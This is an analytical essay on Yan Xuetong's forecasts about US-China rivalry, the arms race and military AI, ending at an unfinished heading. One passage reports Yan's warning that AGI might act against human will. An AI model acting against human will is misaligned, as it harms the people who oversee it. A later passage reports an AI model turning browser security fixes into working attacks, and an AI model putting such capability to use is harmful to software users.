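# Yan Xuetong on the AI arms race and military uses of AI

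## Who is Yan Xuetong, and how does he make his forecasts?

Yan Xuetong (阎学通, born 1952) is a Chinese scholar of international relations and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2018 he has written about how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence, changes the rivalry between China and the United States. His latest forecasts run to 2035. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) writes that the arms race between the two countries "may be relatively intense" by that year, with AI-equipped forces near its centre. He expects that competition in cyberspace may outgrow competition in the physical world, and that the risk of direct war will be low.

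Yan took a degree in English in 1982 and went to work at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He worked there from 1982 to 1984 and again from 1992 to 2000, according to *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 1)* (Thomas, 2024). Between those two periods, he earned a master's degree and, in 1992, a doctorate in political science from the University of California, Berkeley. His teachers there included Kenneth Waltz, who explained war and peace largely by the number of great powers in the international system. Yan then led Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations for years. He no longer runs it, and his Tsinghua profile now lists him as both Honorary Dean and Honorary President. From 2012 to 2023 he was also secretary-general of the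 World Peace Forum, which *YAN Xuetong* (Institute of International and Strategic Studies, Peking University, 2025) describes as China's first high-level security forum with a non-governmental founder.

Yan has many official connections but does not speak for the government. He is a Communist Party member, and older profiles list him on a consultation committee of the Commerce Ministry (World Economic Forum, *Yan Xuetong*) and on the board of China's arms control association (Tsinghua University, *YAN Xuetong*). *The World in 2024 as Viewed by Yan Xuetong (Part 2)* (2024), from Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy debates, describes him as less involved in government policy work than he used to be, but still well connected and freer than most to speak on sensitive subjects.

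Yan has publicly disagreed with Beijing's official positions. He says the world already has two poles, while Beijing calls for a multipolar one. In 2013 he urged China to drop its principle of non-alignment and ally with Russia, though in 2026 he expects Beijing to keep refusing alliances. In the foreword to the English edition of *Inertia of History* (Yan, 2019), his best-known book of forecasts, he attributed one of his errors to the return of the "ultra-leftist politics of the Cultural Revolution", which few people in his position would put in print.

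His theory is called moral realism. Like other realists, Yan assumes that states have no government above them, must look after themselves and define their interests in terms of power. He adds that political leadership decides which states rise, so a rising state overtakes the dominant one when its leaders are better at reform. The "moral" part concerns a great power's reputation, because other states, not the great power itself, judge whether it behaves well.

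### Terms

*Bipolarity* means an international system in which two states are far stronger than all the others, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in the Cold War. A system can be bipolar for decades without *parity*, which is rough equality between the two rivals. csloh's *the world in 2024* reproduces a translated interview from December 2023 in which Yan points out that the Soviet Union also lagged behind the United States, and that the gap between the top two and everyone else matters as much as the gap between them.

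*Strategic stability* is a condition in which neither nuclear power gains by striking first (crisis stability) or by racing to build more arms (arms-race stability). Two countries that keep all their missiles in exposed silos lack this stability, because whichever fires first might disarm the other. The usual remedy is a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being struck first. Missile submarines at sea provide this capability as long as the enemy cannot find them.

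*Intelligentisation* (智能化) is the Chinese term for building AI into weapons, command and military organisation. Examples include a drone that picks its own targets and a headquarters that cuts a layer of staff because software now sorts incoming reports. Yan expects the arms race to involve organisational reforms like the second example as well as new equipment.

Yan forecasts norms rather than arms control for cyberspace and AI. *Arms control* means agreed limits on the number, type or use of weapons, usually with some means of checking compliance. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to give up a whole class of ground-launched missiles and let inspectors check that they had. *Norms* are shared rules of conduct, which may be informal and need not limit what a state builds. The taboo on using nuclear weapons, for example, survived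 while the superpowers built tens of thousands of them.

### The texts

Five sets of texts carry his views on this subject, in this order:

- "The Age of Uneasy Peace", an essay in English for the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, online since December 2018. "Uneasy peace" is his phrase for a rivalry without direct war but with constant mutual fear.
- "Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age", an English article of 2020 in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, which Yan used to edit. By the "digital age" he means the present period, in which digital technology is the main source of wealth and a core matter of security. An abstract from that September, Yan (2020), in *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age*, gives a short version of the argument: technological superiority drives the rivalry more than ideology does, so proxy wars are less likely.
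- A press briefing of 20 June 2023, available in English as *Yan Xuetong says digital space is even more important than people realize*.
- A press briefing of 26 June 2025, also in English, in The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong's press briefing ahead of 13th World Peace Forum* (2025).
- *Inflection of History: International Configuration and Order 2025–2035* (历史的拐点), a book in Chinese, and Yan's own summary of one of its central arguments, which a Chinese blog published on 10 January 2026. The summary exists in English, and Yan reviewed the translation before it appeared.

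That last detail matters for anyone quoting him. The English summary has "may" in almost every forecast, and Yan approved that wording.

### Forecasting by inertia

*Inflection of History* is the sequel to *Inertia of History*, which Yan published in Chinese in 2013 with forecasts for 2023. "Inertia" refers to his view that history stays on its existing course unless human effort is strong enough to change it. He therefore makes forecasts by identifying the large trends in the relative power of states and extending them. He commits to a date, and mocks colleagues who write "in the foreseeable future", which can mean thirty days or thirty years. He thinks scholars in his field can forecast only about ten years ahead, and notes that nobody in the early 1990s foresaw the 2008 financial crisis or the speed of China's growth.

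In an interview with Hu (2016) after the Brexit vote, *学者:中美两极格局或2020年定型 中国需要盟友*, Yan said that prediction starts from a theoretical principle, while guesswork starts from a hunch and collects examples afterwards. By this definition, a trend alone is not a prediction. He based his own forecast about Brexit on the principle that states join international organisations for the benefits and leave only when membership harms them. In 2013 he had asked which members the European Union was harming and which of those were able and willing to leave, and concluded that Britain might well be the first to go.

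His forecast for the Chinese economy illustrates his method. He assumed average growth of about 2% a year for the United States and 8% for China, which gave American output of $19 trillion and Chinese output of $17 trillion by the end of 2023. He then assumed the yuan would rise by about 20%, which lifted the Chinese figure to $20 trillion and put China ahead. But China's GDP was 64.5% of the American figure in the first half of 2023, down from 77.3% in 2021, according to an estimate in the South China Morning Post's January 2024 report *China's strength gap with the US will widen as competition deepens*.

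This miss is awkward for the theory because Yan misjudged leadership, which moral realism says matters most. He had made the growth forecast depend on reform, and he trusted China's new leaders to carry out the reforms because the Cultural Revolution had marked their generation. Yet in the book's preface he said that he was treating Chinese domestic politics as a constant. He has since emphasized leadership more. In *Yan Xuetong*, an essay on Chinese scholarship, Yan (2026) argues that structure changes too slowly to explain sharp turns in policy and that his colleagues should study decision-makers. Yet his summary of the 2035 forecasts discusses at some length who might govern the United States and has no comparable discussion of who might govern China.

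He still relies on inertia when forecasting war. At the June 2025 briefing, he said he was confident that East Asia would have no war in the next five years. He argued that the region had been at peace since the Cambodian war ended in 1991, and that this peace could continue through "the inertia of historical development".

### The 82.3% score

In the 2013 preface, Yan also said how he wanted to be judged. He wrote that a forecaster who is right 65% of the time has a scientific method, one who is right 75% of the time is worth consulting, and one who is right 85% of the time gives forecasts people can act on, because the gains from 85 correct decisions outweigh the losses from 15 wrong ones.

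He returned to the question on 13 January 2024, at a Tsinghua seminar on the book. His own account, published in English as *Yan Xuetong* on The East is Read, covers 298 predictions. He left out two for lack of 2023 data and counted 243.5 of the remaining 296 (82.3%) as correct and 52.5 as wrong. The half-point came from a prediction that China and the United States would have the most internet users in 2023. China came first, but India had passed the United States the year before.

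It is less clear who scored the predictions. Global Times' *Based on historical inertia, how will international relations develop?* (2024) reported that Yan's own institute organised the seminar and that more than ten specialists spoke there. Yan gave the overall assessment himself. He calls the figures "preliminary statistics", names no outside scorer and gives no item-by-item list. He compares each prediction with the facts of 2023 and allows half marks, but states no other general rule for what counts as correct.

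The forecast that mattered most to Yan was that a bipolar order would form by 2023, and he counts it as correct. It was a bold forecast in China at the time. When a newspaper polled its readers online about his superpower thesis at the turn of 2012, 87.6% of 13,283 respondents rejected it. Whether he was right depends on the definition of bipolarity. At the seminar that reviewed the book, Diao Daming of Renmin University said that the world would not become bipolar and that different fields would have different power structures. Yan's forecast about North Korea is easier to check. He predicted that it would keep its nuclear arsenal and stop testing by 2023, and its last nuclear test was in September 2017.

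But some of Yan's security forecasts were clearly wrong. He expected the maritime disputes in the South China Sea to soften, but by 2023 China and the Philippines were in open confrontation over a reef. He also expected China's neighbours to go on relying on China for trade and the United States for protection, but several moved closer to Washington on both. The score does not include an earlier failure. In 2000 he began predicting that a military conflict would break out in the Taiwan Strait before 2008. None did, and he published an apology in *Who will maintain peaceful cross-Strait relations?* (Yan, 2008).

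Few scholars of international politics date their forecasts, count them and publish the failures, and Yan deserves credit for doing so by a standard he had set ten years earlier. The errors are informative regardless of who marked them. They cluster in the last two years of the decade. Many involve leaders who broke a trend to protect their own hold on power, and Yan cites Russia's annexation of Crimea and Israel's war in Gaza as examples. Others were too favourable to China, which he attributes to national pride.

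The percentage is much less informative. Yan concedes that a forecast of what everyone already expects adds little even when it comes true, and the 2013 book has plenty of those, such as continued turbulence in Africa and no Latin American country joining the developed world. Someone who assumed that 2023 would look like 2013 might also have scored quite well, and Yan offers no such baseline. Many of the 298 items are also linked, since the predictions about China's relative weight all depend on its growth rate. The score also counts every item equally. Yan's argument for the 85% threshold works if the stakes are roughly equal from one decision to the next, but 85 correct forecasts about trade and internet users would not compensate a government that prepared for peace and got a war between nuclear powers.

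The score is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate the 2035 forecasts will be, and Yan has already changed one of their main premises. At a seminar in January 2024, he said that the gap in strength between China and the United States might widen over the following ten years, without giving reasons, according to the South China Morning Post. Two years later he expects it to narrow, partly because of Donald Trump's second term, and his arms-race forecast relies on that. Changing his mind after a change of president is consistent with a theory about leaders, but it also shows that a ten-year forecast can be out of date within two years. The new forecasts will also be harder to score. In 2013 Yan mostly wrote that things "will" happen, which later readers can check. His new forecast that an arms race "may be relatively intense" is compatible with a mild one, and without a probability,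 readers can't fairly call it right or wrong.

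## Why does he expect the US and China to compete in technology and not go to war?

Yan's two main reasons are that nuclear weapons make a war between the United States and China too dangerous, and that the digital economy makes it unprofitable, because no army can capture the skills that now make a country rich. Many other scholars share the nuclear argument, which dates from the Cold War. The digital argument is more his own, and it is the one connected to AI.

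### Nuclear weapons

In *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, Yan called the risk of direct war between the US and China "minimal" because any fight between them could end in a nuclear exchange. He did not think missile defences would change this, since neither country can build a shield that stops every warhead in a counterattack. He thought the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would, if anything, strengthen deterrence, because both countries would improve their second-strike capabilities.

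He applied the same reasoning to Iran in June 2025. After American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, a Russian television interviewer asked him whether this would start a world war. He said it would not, according to The East is Read's transcript of his briefing that week, because nuclear weapons restrain superpowers, though the fighting might escalate. But he also said at the briefing that wars were becoming more frequent and longer, and that the bombing might push other countries to seek nuclear weapons.

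Events since then fit his remark, as war in Iran and a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 did not lead to a US–China war. Chen's *US economic gap over China to widen* reports that the strategist Kishore Mahbubani even thought these events might steady relations between the two countries. Øystein Tunsjø, a Norwegian scholar who builds on Waltz's theory, also expects the prospect of nuclear war to prevent an all-out conflict, according to The National Interest's *America Is Navigating a Bipolar Era Amid a Growing Chinese Threat*.

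But nuclear weapons are better at limiting wars than at preventing them. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet they fought a four-day air war, one of the conflicts Yan listed in June 2025. A similar few days of combat between American and Chinese forces would be far from a world war, but it would still prove his forecast wrong. He therefore needs another reason to expect that the two countries won't start fighting at all.

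### Data and wealth

Yan (2021), in *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, concludes that economic competition will not drive China and the United States to war. States have often fought over land, oil and ore because these made them rich and because one state's gain was another's loss. Yan argues that data is the opposite kind of resource, because using a digital service creates more data, whereas oil is used up when it is burned.

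At the June 2023 briefing, Yan explained how data becomes wealth. Raw data must be processed to be useful, just as timber must be made into a table. But a table that sits in a warehouse earns nothing, so a company also needs technology to sell what it has made. His example was Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, which passes a passenger's name and location to a driver. The driver earns a fare, and the trip produces more data. Better technology speeds up every stage, so the country with the best technology gets richer fastest.

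The US and China are competing for a lead in innovation, and Yan thinks neither conquest nor ideology can secure it. Yan (2024), in *Counter-Globalization and China's Foreign Policy Option*, writes that changing another country's regime doesn't guarantee technological superiority over a rival. During the Cold War, each superpower fought proxy wars to bring other countries over to its system. He sees little point in that now, because converting an ally does not produce better technology, such as faster chips.

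Yan also argues that an attacker can now damage a country's facilities or stir up its politics without crossing the border. He therefore ranks cybersecurity above territorial security, and in the 2021 article he says that war cannot improve cybersecurity.

At the 2023 briefing, Yan said that the digital economy had grown 1.5 times as fast as the world economy since 2015 and was close to or above 50% of GDP in major countries. In 2021, he had put it at more than half of GDP in the United States and nearly 40% in China, "broadly defined".

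The definition matters a great deal, because broad definitions include the extra output that farms, factories and shops produce by using digital tools. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which counts mainly hardware, software, telecommunications and online commerce, put the digital economy at about 10% of American GDP in 2022. So data and digital technology are the main source of wealth only under a broad definition, and much of the output it includes is physical goods that still need land, energy and raw materials. The growth figure also implies a slower change than Yan suggests. If the whole economy grows by 3% a year and the digital part by 4.5%, the digital share takes about 15 years to rise from 40% to 50%.

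His argument depends on technology being a better route to wealth than conquest, not on the exact percentages. Technology plausibly is the better route for both countries on either definition. But the same was arguably true for industrial economies long before the digital age, and they still fought two world wars.

### Chips and technical standards

Yan's main example of the new competition is the computer chip. He told the 2023 briefing that during the Cold War neither Washington nor Moscow would have passed a law about a single product to compete with the other, but the United States now treats the chip as the core of its competition with China. He takes this as a sign that technological advantage has replaced ideology as the motive.

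Yan says the United States is trying to preserve its lead over China. If China can't catch up in technology, he argues, its wealth will grow more slowly and it will stay behind. He calls the method "small yard, high wall". The yard is a small group of technologically strong countries that work together, and the wall keeps China out. American officials usually say "high fence", and by the yard they mean a short list of sensitive technologies, which they guard strictly while leaving other trade alone. Yan's version makes the policy sound more like a hostile bloc. But he recognises in the 2024 article that the policy has limits. Washington still wants access to Chinese consumers, so it tries to hold back China's technology without cutting off its whole economy the way it cut off the Soviet Union's.

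China's response is a supply chain of its own, which Yan calls "internal circulation". China would still cooperate internationally where it can, but it would have a domestic substitute wherever the United States shuts it out.

He expects the contest to move from products to technical standards, the specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Once a country has built its networks to one standard, switching is expensive, so the power whose standard spreads furthest keeps its customers. Yan cites the standards strategy that the US government published in May 2023. Price also matters, because even a brilliant technology won't become the world standard if nobody can afford it. A country wins this kind of competition by persuading others to buy its technology, and war would not help it do that.

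Yan's argument is weakest on chips. He treats the difference between a 3-nanometre and a 24-nanometre chip as a matter of standards, but it is mostly a matter of who can manufacture the smaller one. Very few factories can, and most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Advanced chips resemble oil more than data, because they come from particular places and a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to others.

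### "Uneasy peace" and the "new Cold War"

In the 2018 essay, digital technology was only part of Yan's explanation. He expected the US and China to compete for consumer markets and technological advantage, with disputes about trade, investment and intellectual property. He thought China would avoid war mainly because it depended on exports and feared losing access to American and allied markets. He also wrote that proxy wars "cannot be ruled out".

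Digital technology became the main basis of Yan's argument in 2020. In *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, Yan (2020) forecast an order with no direct war and few proxy wars. That autumn he told a Harvard audience that cyber protection had replaced troops, bases and navies in defining national security, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age*. He added the contrast between data and natural resources in the 2021 article, and chips and standards in the 2023 briefing.

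AI entered Yan's argument later. In 2024 he mentioned ChatGPT as an area where China had to compete, arguing that a person with an AI assistant can produce as much as a factory. He did not mention AI in his remarks at the June 2025 briefing, although the forum announced there had panels on AI regulation and on AI in armed conflict. In the January 2026 summary of his book, he describes AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, as arenas of competition in their own right. He also writes that AGI might act against human will, with consequences perhaps as severe as a nuclear winter. AGI gives the two governments a shared danger, which data and chips did not.

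Throughout these years he has rejected the label "new Cold War". He defines a cold war by ideological expansion, proxy wars and the threat of nuclear weapons, and finds only the nuclear threat in today's rivalry. In his view, China has no ideology it can export, and American liberals are too busy dealing with populism at home to spread theirs. He also mocked commentators for finding a new version of Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech in one speech after another by Trump's officials. He argued that if people keep announcing the start of a new cold war, it has not started. He dates the uneasy peace from Brexit in 2016, and said in 2023 that it would last at least ten more years and perhaps twenty.

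Not everyone accepts this. In 2020, the Chinese Journal of International Politics published Yan's article in the same issue as "Preventing the China-U.S. Cold War from Turning Hot", by the American scholar Christopher Layne. We can learn little about the danger from the label, though, because Yan's definition of a cold war requires proxy wars, and whether they will happen is part of what he is trying to forecast.

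Yan's reasons have changed, but his conclusion has not. In 2018 he based much of his argument on trade dependence, which years of tariffs and export controls then weakened. In 2021 he based it on data, and by 2026 he relies more on the narrowing military gap between the two countries. These reasons are compatible, and having several independent ones strengthens his forecast. But a reader may wonder whether any change in the world would have led him to predict a war.

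### The exception for Trump's second term

In his book, Yan does forecast that the rivalry could escalate into a crisis during Donald Trump's second term, and that the risk of war could fall under later presidents, according to the South China Morning Post's *How narrowing China-US gap could reshape global power play by 2035* (2026). He estimates that the two governments could have fewer than 20 official channels of dialogue by the end of the term, down from more than 100 when Trump first took office.

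In his 2026 summary, Yan warns that Trump's "gangster-style extortion tactics" could turn economic competition into military conflict. He thinks Trump takes such risks because the United States is still much stronger than China, and that a later president facing a stronger China may not dare to take them.

This is hard to reconcile with some of his other statements. In 2021 he wrote that economic competition would not drive the two countries to war, and in June 2025 he forecast five years without war in East Asia, a period that includes the rest of Trump's term. If tariffs and threats can lead to war, then the nature of data is not what prevents it, and a lot depends on who is in office. That fits moral realism, which stresses leaders, better than it fits the digital argument. Yan does not explain how a trade dispute would become a shooting war, though there is a precedent in Japan's attack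 on Pearl Harbor in 1941, months after the United States cut off Japan's oil.

Yan was less worried about Trump before the 2024 election. In July 2024 he said that Trump would be more careful than Joe Biden to prevent a war across the Taiwan Strait, according to Xie, in *Yan Xuetong on Trump, US-China and the World in 2034 (Part 1)*. Within eighteen months, Yan was treating Trump as the main exception to his forecast. Both views can be right, since the first concerns Taiwan and the second concerns economic pressure.

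The crisis has not happened so far. When he launched the book in January 2026, Yan said he was "not that optimistic" about Trump's planned visit to Beijing, because Trump had started a trade war soon after his 2017 visit. The 2026 summit went ahead, and Jia, a researcher in Shanghai, says both governments now speak of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In September 2026, Ang (2026), in *The U.S. should be 'more confident' and less worried about losing ground*, described relations as thawing. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so this is early evidence, but it slightly weakens the case for the exception and slightly supports the wider forecast.

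### Can technology rivalry create its own danger?

Yan's digital argument removes greed as a motive for war, but states also fight out of fear. In *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics* (2025), Ziyuan Wang of China Foreign Affairs University shows how data can cause that fear. Wang uses the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself frighten another, whose response then frightens the first.

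Yan's account begins in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence was collecting through the internet. Beijing already feared foreign subversion, so it tightened its control of data, required operators of critical infrastructure to store important data in China, and took small stakes in technology companies that gave officials a say in their decisions. Didi, Yan's example of how data creates wealth, had to leave the New York Stock Exchange under these rules. Washington believed Beijing was gathering data it could use against Americans. It restricted Huawei's business with American companies in 2019, and in 2020 it tried to shut Chinese companies out of its networks and to ban transactions with the owners of TikTok and WeChat. Beijing took this as proof of hostility and began building its own digital infrastructure.

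Wang's best evidence is the timing. If the two countries were simply fighting for supremacy, Washington should have begun cutting technology ties under Barack Obama, when they already had serious disputes over hacking. Instead they reached an agreement on cyber behaviour in 2015, and Chinese attacks fell sharply. Washington began to cut ties only after Russia interfered in the 2016 election and made Americans worry about subversion. A single case can't rule out other explanations, such as Trump's hostility to trade with China or the growth of Chinese technology companies over the same years.

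Wang agrees with Yan that one country's use of data does not leave less for others, but he argues that the rivalry grew anyway because each government feared what the other might do with the data. He explains suspicion and decoupling and does not predict war, so his findings fit the "uneasy" half of Yan's phrase well. But they weaken the 2018 version of the argument, because each round of decoupling removes some of the trade that was supposed to make Beijing cautious.

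### Taiwan

Taiwan is the biggest problem for Yan's forecast that the US and China won't go to war. In a 2018 interview, he said his greatest worry for the next ten years was Taiwanese independence and the US–China standoff it could cause, according to The China Project's *Yan Xuetong and Xi Jinping on China's place in the world*. In an essay that year, he wrote that an independence referendum was probably a red line for Beijing. If China then used force and the United States came to Taiwan's aid, he wrote, the result could easily be a full-scale war.

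Yan told a journalist in 2023 that the chance of a proxy war is "almost zero" if the US and China can manage the Taiwan Strait and resolve their conflicts peacefully (Zichen, 2023, *Yan Xuetong on Blinken's China visit, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, etc*). This reassurance is close to circular, since it depends on the two sides settling their conflicts without war. As evidence that Beijing wanted peace, Yan pointed to a plan for closer economic integration between Taiwan and Fujian, the province opposite. He also accused Washington of using Taiwan to contain China and expected the friction to continue.

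In June 2025 he answered more firmly that China's forces were now strong enough to keep order in the region and that no outside power would decide whether there was a war. According to a digest by csloh, he has also argued that Beijing won't set a timetable for reunification while economic growth is its main concern, and that accidents in the strait would not become a full-scale war.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Beijing is in no hurry, but none of them comes from the digital argument. China claims Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and would do so even if the island made no chips. The chip factories raise the stakes for both sides, but they also give both a reason for caution, because a war could destroy them. AI now adds to the dispute. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported an academic's warning that China could lose leverage over Taiwan if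 it falls behind in the AI race. On that view, the contests over technology and territory are connected, whereas Yan expects competition over technology to displace competition over territory.

### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that a major power will still fight for land in the digital age. Yan had written in his 2018 essay that Russia might not shy away from war in trying to keep its influence in eastern Europe, and his forecast of peace was always about the United States and China. The war also fits his nuclear argument, since NATO has armed Ukraine without fighting Russia directly.

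At the 2023 briefing, he cited the war in Ukraine as evidence that digital power is important. He said Russia was far stronger on the ground but weaker than NATO in cyberspace, where NATO was in effect taking part in the war. He estimated that 100,000 to 200,000 people had died and called this a historical regression, though not to the level of Korea or Vietnam, where millions died. He also said the war had only harmed China. Western companies were moving investment away, Chinese firms faced sanctions, and European navies were sending more forces to Asia. Some Chinese readers had told him that even a schoolchild could see how China benefited from the United States being tied down in Europe.

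Two of his remarks that day weaken his case. He credited Chinese diplomacy with removing the risk that the war in Ukraine would become a nuclear war. If that risk was real, nuclear weapons don't limit escalation by themselves, and governments have to work to limit it. He also called proxy wars outdated, comparing them to sending telegrams in the age of WeChat, though he was speaking sixteen months into the war and NATO was supplying Ukraine. The American Enterprise Institute's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026) instead describes great-power proxy wars as the norm, from Ukraine to the Red Sea.

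Yan can reply that none of these is a proxy war between the United States and China, and that both countries have more to lose than Russia, whose digital economy he considers badly underdeveloped. This defence is fair, but it assumes that leaders weigh costs as he does. Russia's leaders invaded Ukraine even though they had nuclear weapons, export income and strong economic reasons not to.

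## What arms race does he foresee, and would AI weapons and cyberattacks make war more likely?

Yan expects the arms race between the United States and China to intensify and war between them to become less likely, both because their forces are becoming more equal. Chinese scholars who study AI and nuclear weapons mostly agree with him about the race. But they worry that AI could help one country find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that it could leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis.

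### The forecast for 2035

In his 2026 summary, Yan writes that the gap in the scale and quality of the two countries' military equipment "may narrow further" over the next decade. He argues that, in theory, the closer two rivals are in military strength, the more each wants an advantage and the harder they race. He doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that a modest improvement can put one of two near-equals ahead, while it changes little between a strong country and a weak one.

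Yan also thinks smarter weapons make it necessary to reorganise the military. An officer who directs fifty drones, for instance, does not fit into a squadron with one pilot per aircraft. China has already begun to reorganise. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created separate forces for cyberspace, space and information networks. Yan's date also matches Xi Jinping's goal of having China's military "basically modernized" by 2035, a plan with AI at its core (Qi 2026, *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*).

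Yan does not expect China to equal the United States in everything. He thinks the United States may still have more military partners than China in 2035, though the partnerships would be looser, and that China may still have less influence over international security because it has no allies.

Yan gives no figures for spending or weapons in the summary. His military forecasts there do not mention autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or the use of AI in nuclear command. Any position on these that people attribute to him based on the summary is an inference from his general argument.

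### Why would equal rivals be less likely to fight?

Yan's main reason is deterrence. He thinks a narrower gap would add to the deterrence that nuclear weapons already provide. If each military can hurt the other badly, both governments have more reason to avoid a fight. He adds that a more intense arms race would make them more anxious about war, so preventing war and escalation might become the main subject of their military talks. But he expects those talks to stay at a senior level, which would leave the officers closest to an incident without contacts on the other side.

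He also thinks equal rivals misread each other less. A much stronger country tends to seek a quick victory, while a much weaker one tries to drag the contest out. Countries of similar strength respond in kind, so each recognises what the other is doing. He gives the example of trade, where China answered Trump's tariffs with proportionate measures in 2018. Yan says Trump did not expect an equally firm response in 2025.

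This example only partly supports his argument. China responded in kind while it was still the weaker country, so responding in kind does not depend on parity, and Trump misjudged the response even though he had seen it before. Similar strategies can also be dangerous if they are the wrong ones. In 1914 the general staffs of several European powers planned rapid offensives, and because their plans were similar, each was under more pressure to mobilise first.

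Yan cites the Cold War as historical evidence, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union were more likely to go to war in its early years than after they reached a relative strategic balance. The most dangerous crises fit this pattern. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis came in 1962, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union reached rough nuclear parity around 1970, and no later crisis came as close to war as the one over Cuba.

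But parity was not the only change. After the Cuban missile crisis the two governments set up a hotline, and from 1972 they signed agreements limiting their strategic weapons. These changes make the effect of parity alone hard to measure, though they are not a decisive objection, since parity may have made the agreements easier to reach. Parity also could not prevent or correct a computer error like the one in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

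Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, predicts the reverse of Yan's forecast. It holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the leading state. Even if parity is safe, the leading state may fight before then, while it still has an advantage. Yan accepts that the years before parity are more dangerous, but he blames American confidence under Trump rather than fear of decline.

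### Is the gap narrowing?

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 to invite bids from companies. They used keyword searches and language models to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect ships and submarines, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as an effort to counter American strengths at sea.

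These documents support Yan's forecast of a race in intelligent equipment. They are weaker evidence that China is catching up, because they show what the military wanted to buy rather than what it uses now. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. None was for a major weapons system, and the researchers had no access to classified documents.

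In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, CSET researchers think that China's fast, cheap experiments will keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, but that the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. China also lacks some of the data it needs to train military AI, such as the electronic signatures of foreign radars, partly because its forces have fought so little. The researchers found that several Chinese projects closely resemble American ones, including a Pentagon programme to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. This fits Yan's expectation that the two powers will become more alike.

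Civilian AI gives another indication of China's lag, because the Chinese military uses it. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from CSET's observatory ETO, reports that the military has asked for a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed. Researchers can therefore estimate China's lag from how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that the best open ones reach now.

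| Estimate | Models | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The general estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the first cyber estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the other in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

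It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so China has gained ground there. On general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's estimate is also about three. By these estimates, the gap is narrow and roughly steady. They are only a proxy, since they compare open models with closed ones and leave out whatever either country keeps secret.

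A lead of a few months in AI models matters little if a military takes years to turn a model into a working weapon, so a country that adopts AI faster could overtake one with better models. Yan's premise is therefore plausible, though the evidence from 2026 supports the claim that the gap is narrow better than the claim that it is shrinking.

### Cyberattacks without a border or a rule

At his 2023 briefing, Yan's example of an attack that needs no troops was the American cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities. He seems to have meant Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges by changing their speed, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

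He also argued that no rule defines when a cyberattack counts as taking part in a war, which left the status of NATO's cyber role in Ukraine unclear. Russia could therefore ignore NATO's help and avoid a wider war. But the ambiguity can also be dangerous, because one government may see an operation as routine when the other sees it as an attack.

In the 2026 summary, he warns that cyberattacks could escalate into military conflict in the physical world. He expects Beijing and Washington to develop some norms to prevent this, so his forecast of peace partly depends on an agreement that does not yet exist.

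Stuxnet supports both his hope and his worry. Iran did not respond with military force, so a destructive cyberattack need not start a war. But the attack did not settle the dispute, and in June 2025 American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites. Iran was also far weaker than the United States, and by Yan's reasoning an equal would be more likely to respond in kind.

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI model GLM-5.3 had used unreleased fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. As more groups can afford such attacks, a government under attack will find it harder to know whether the other superpower is responsible.

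### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

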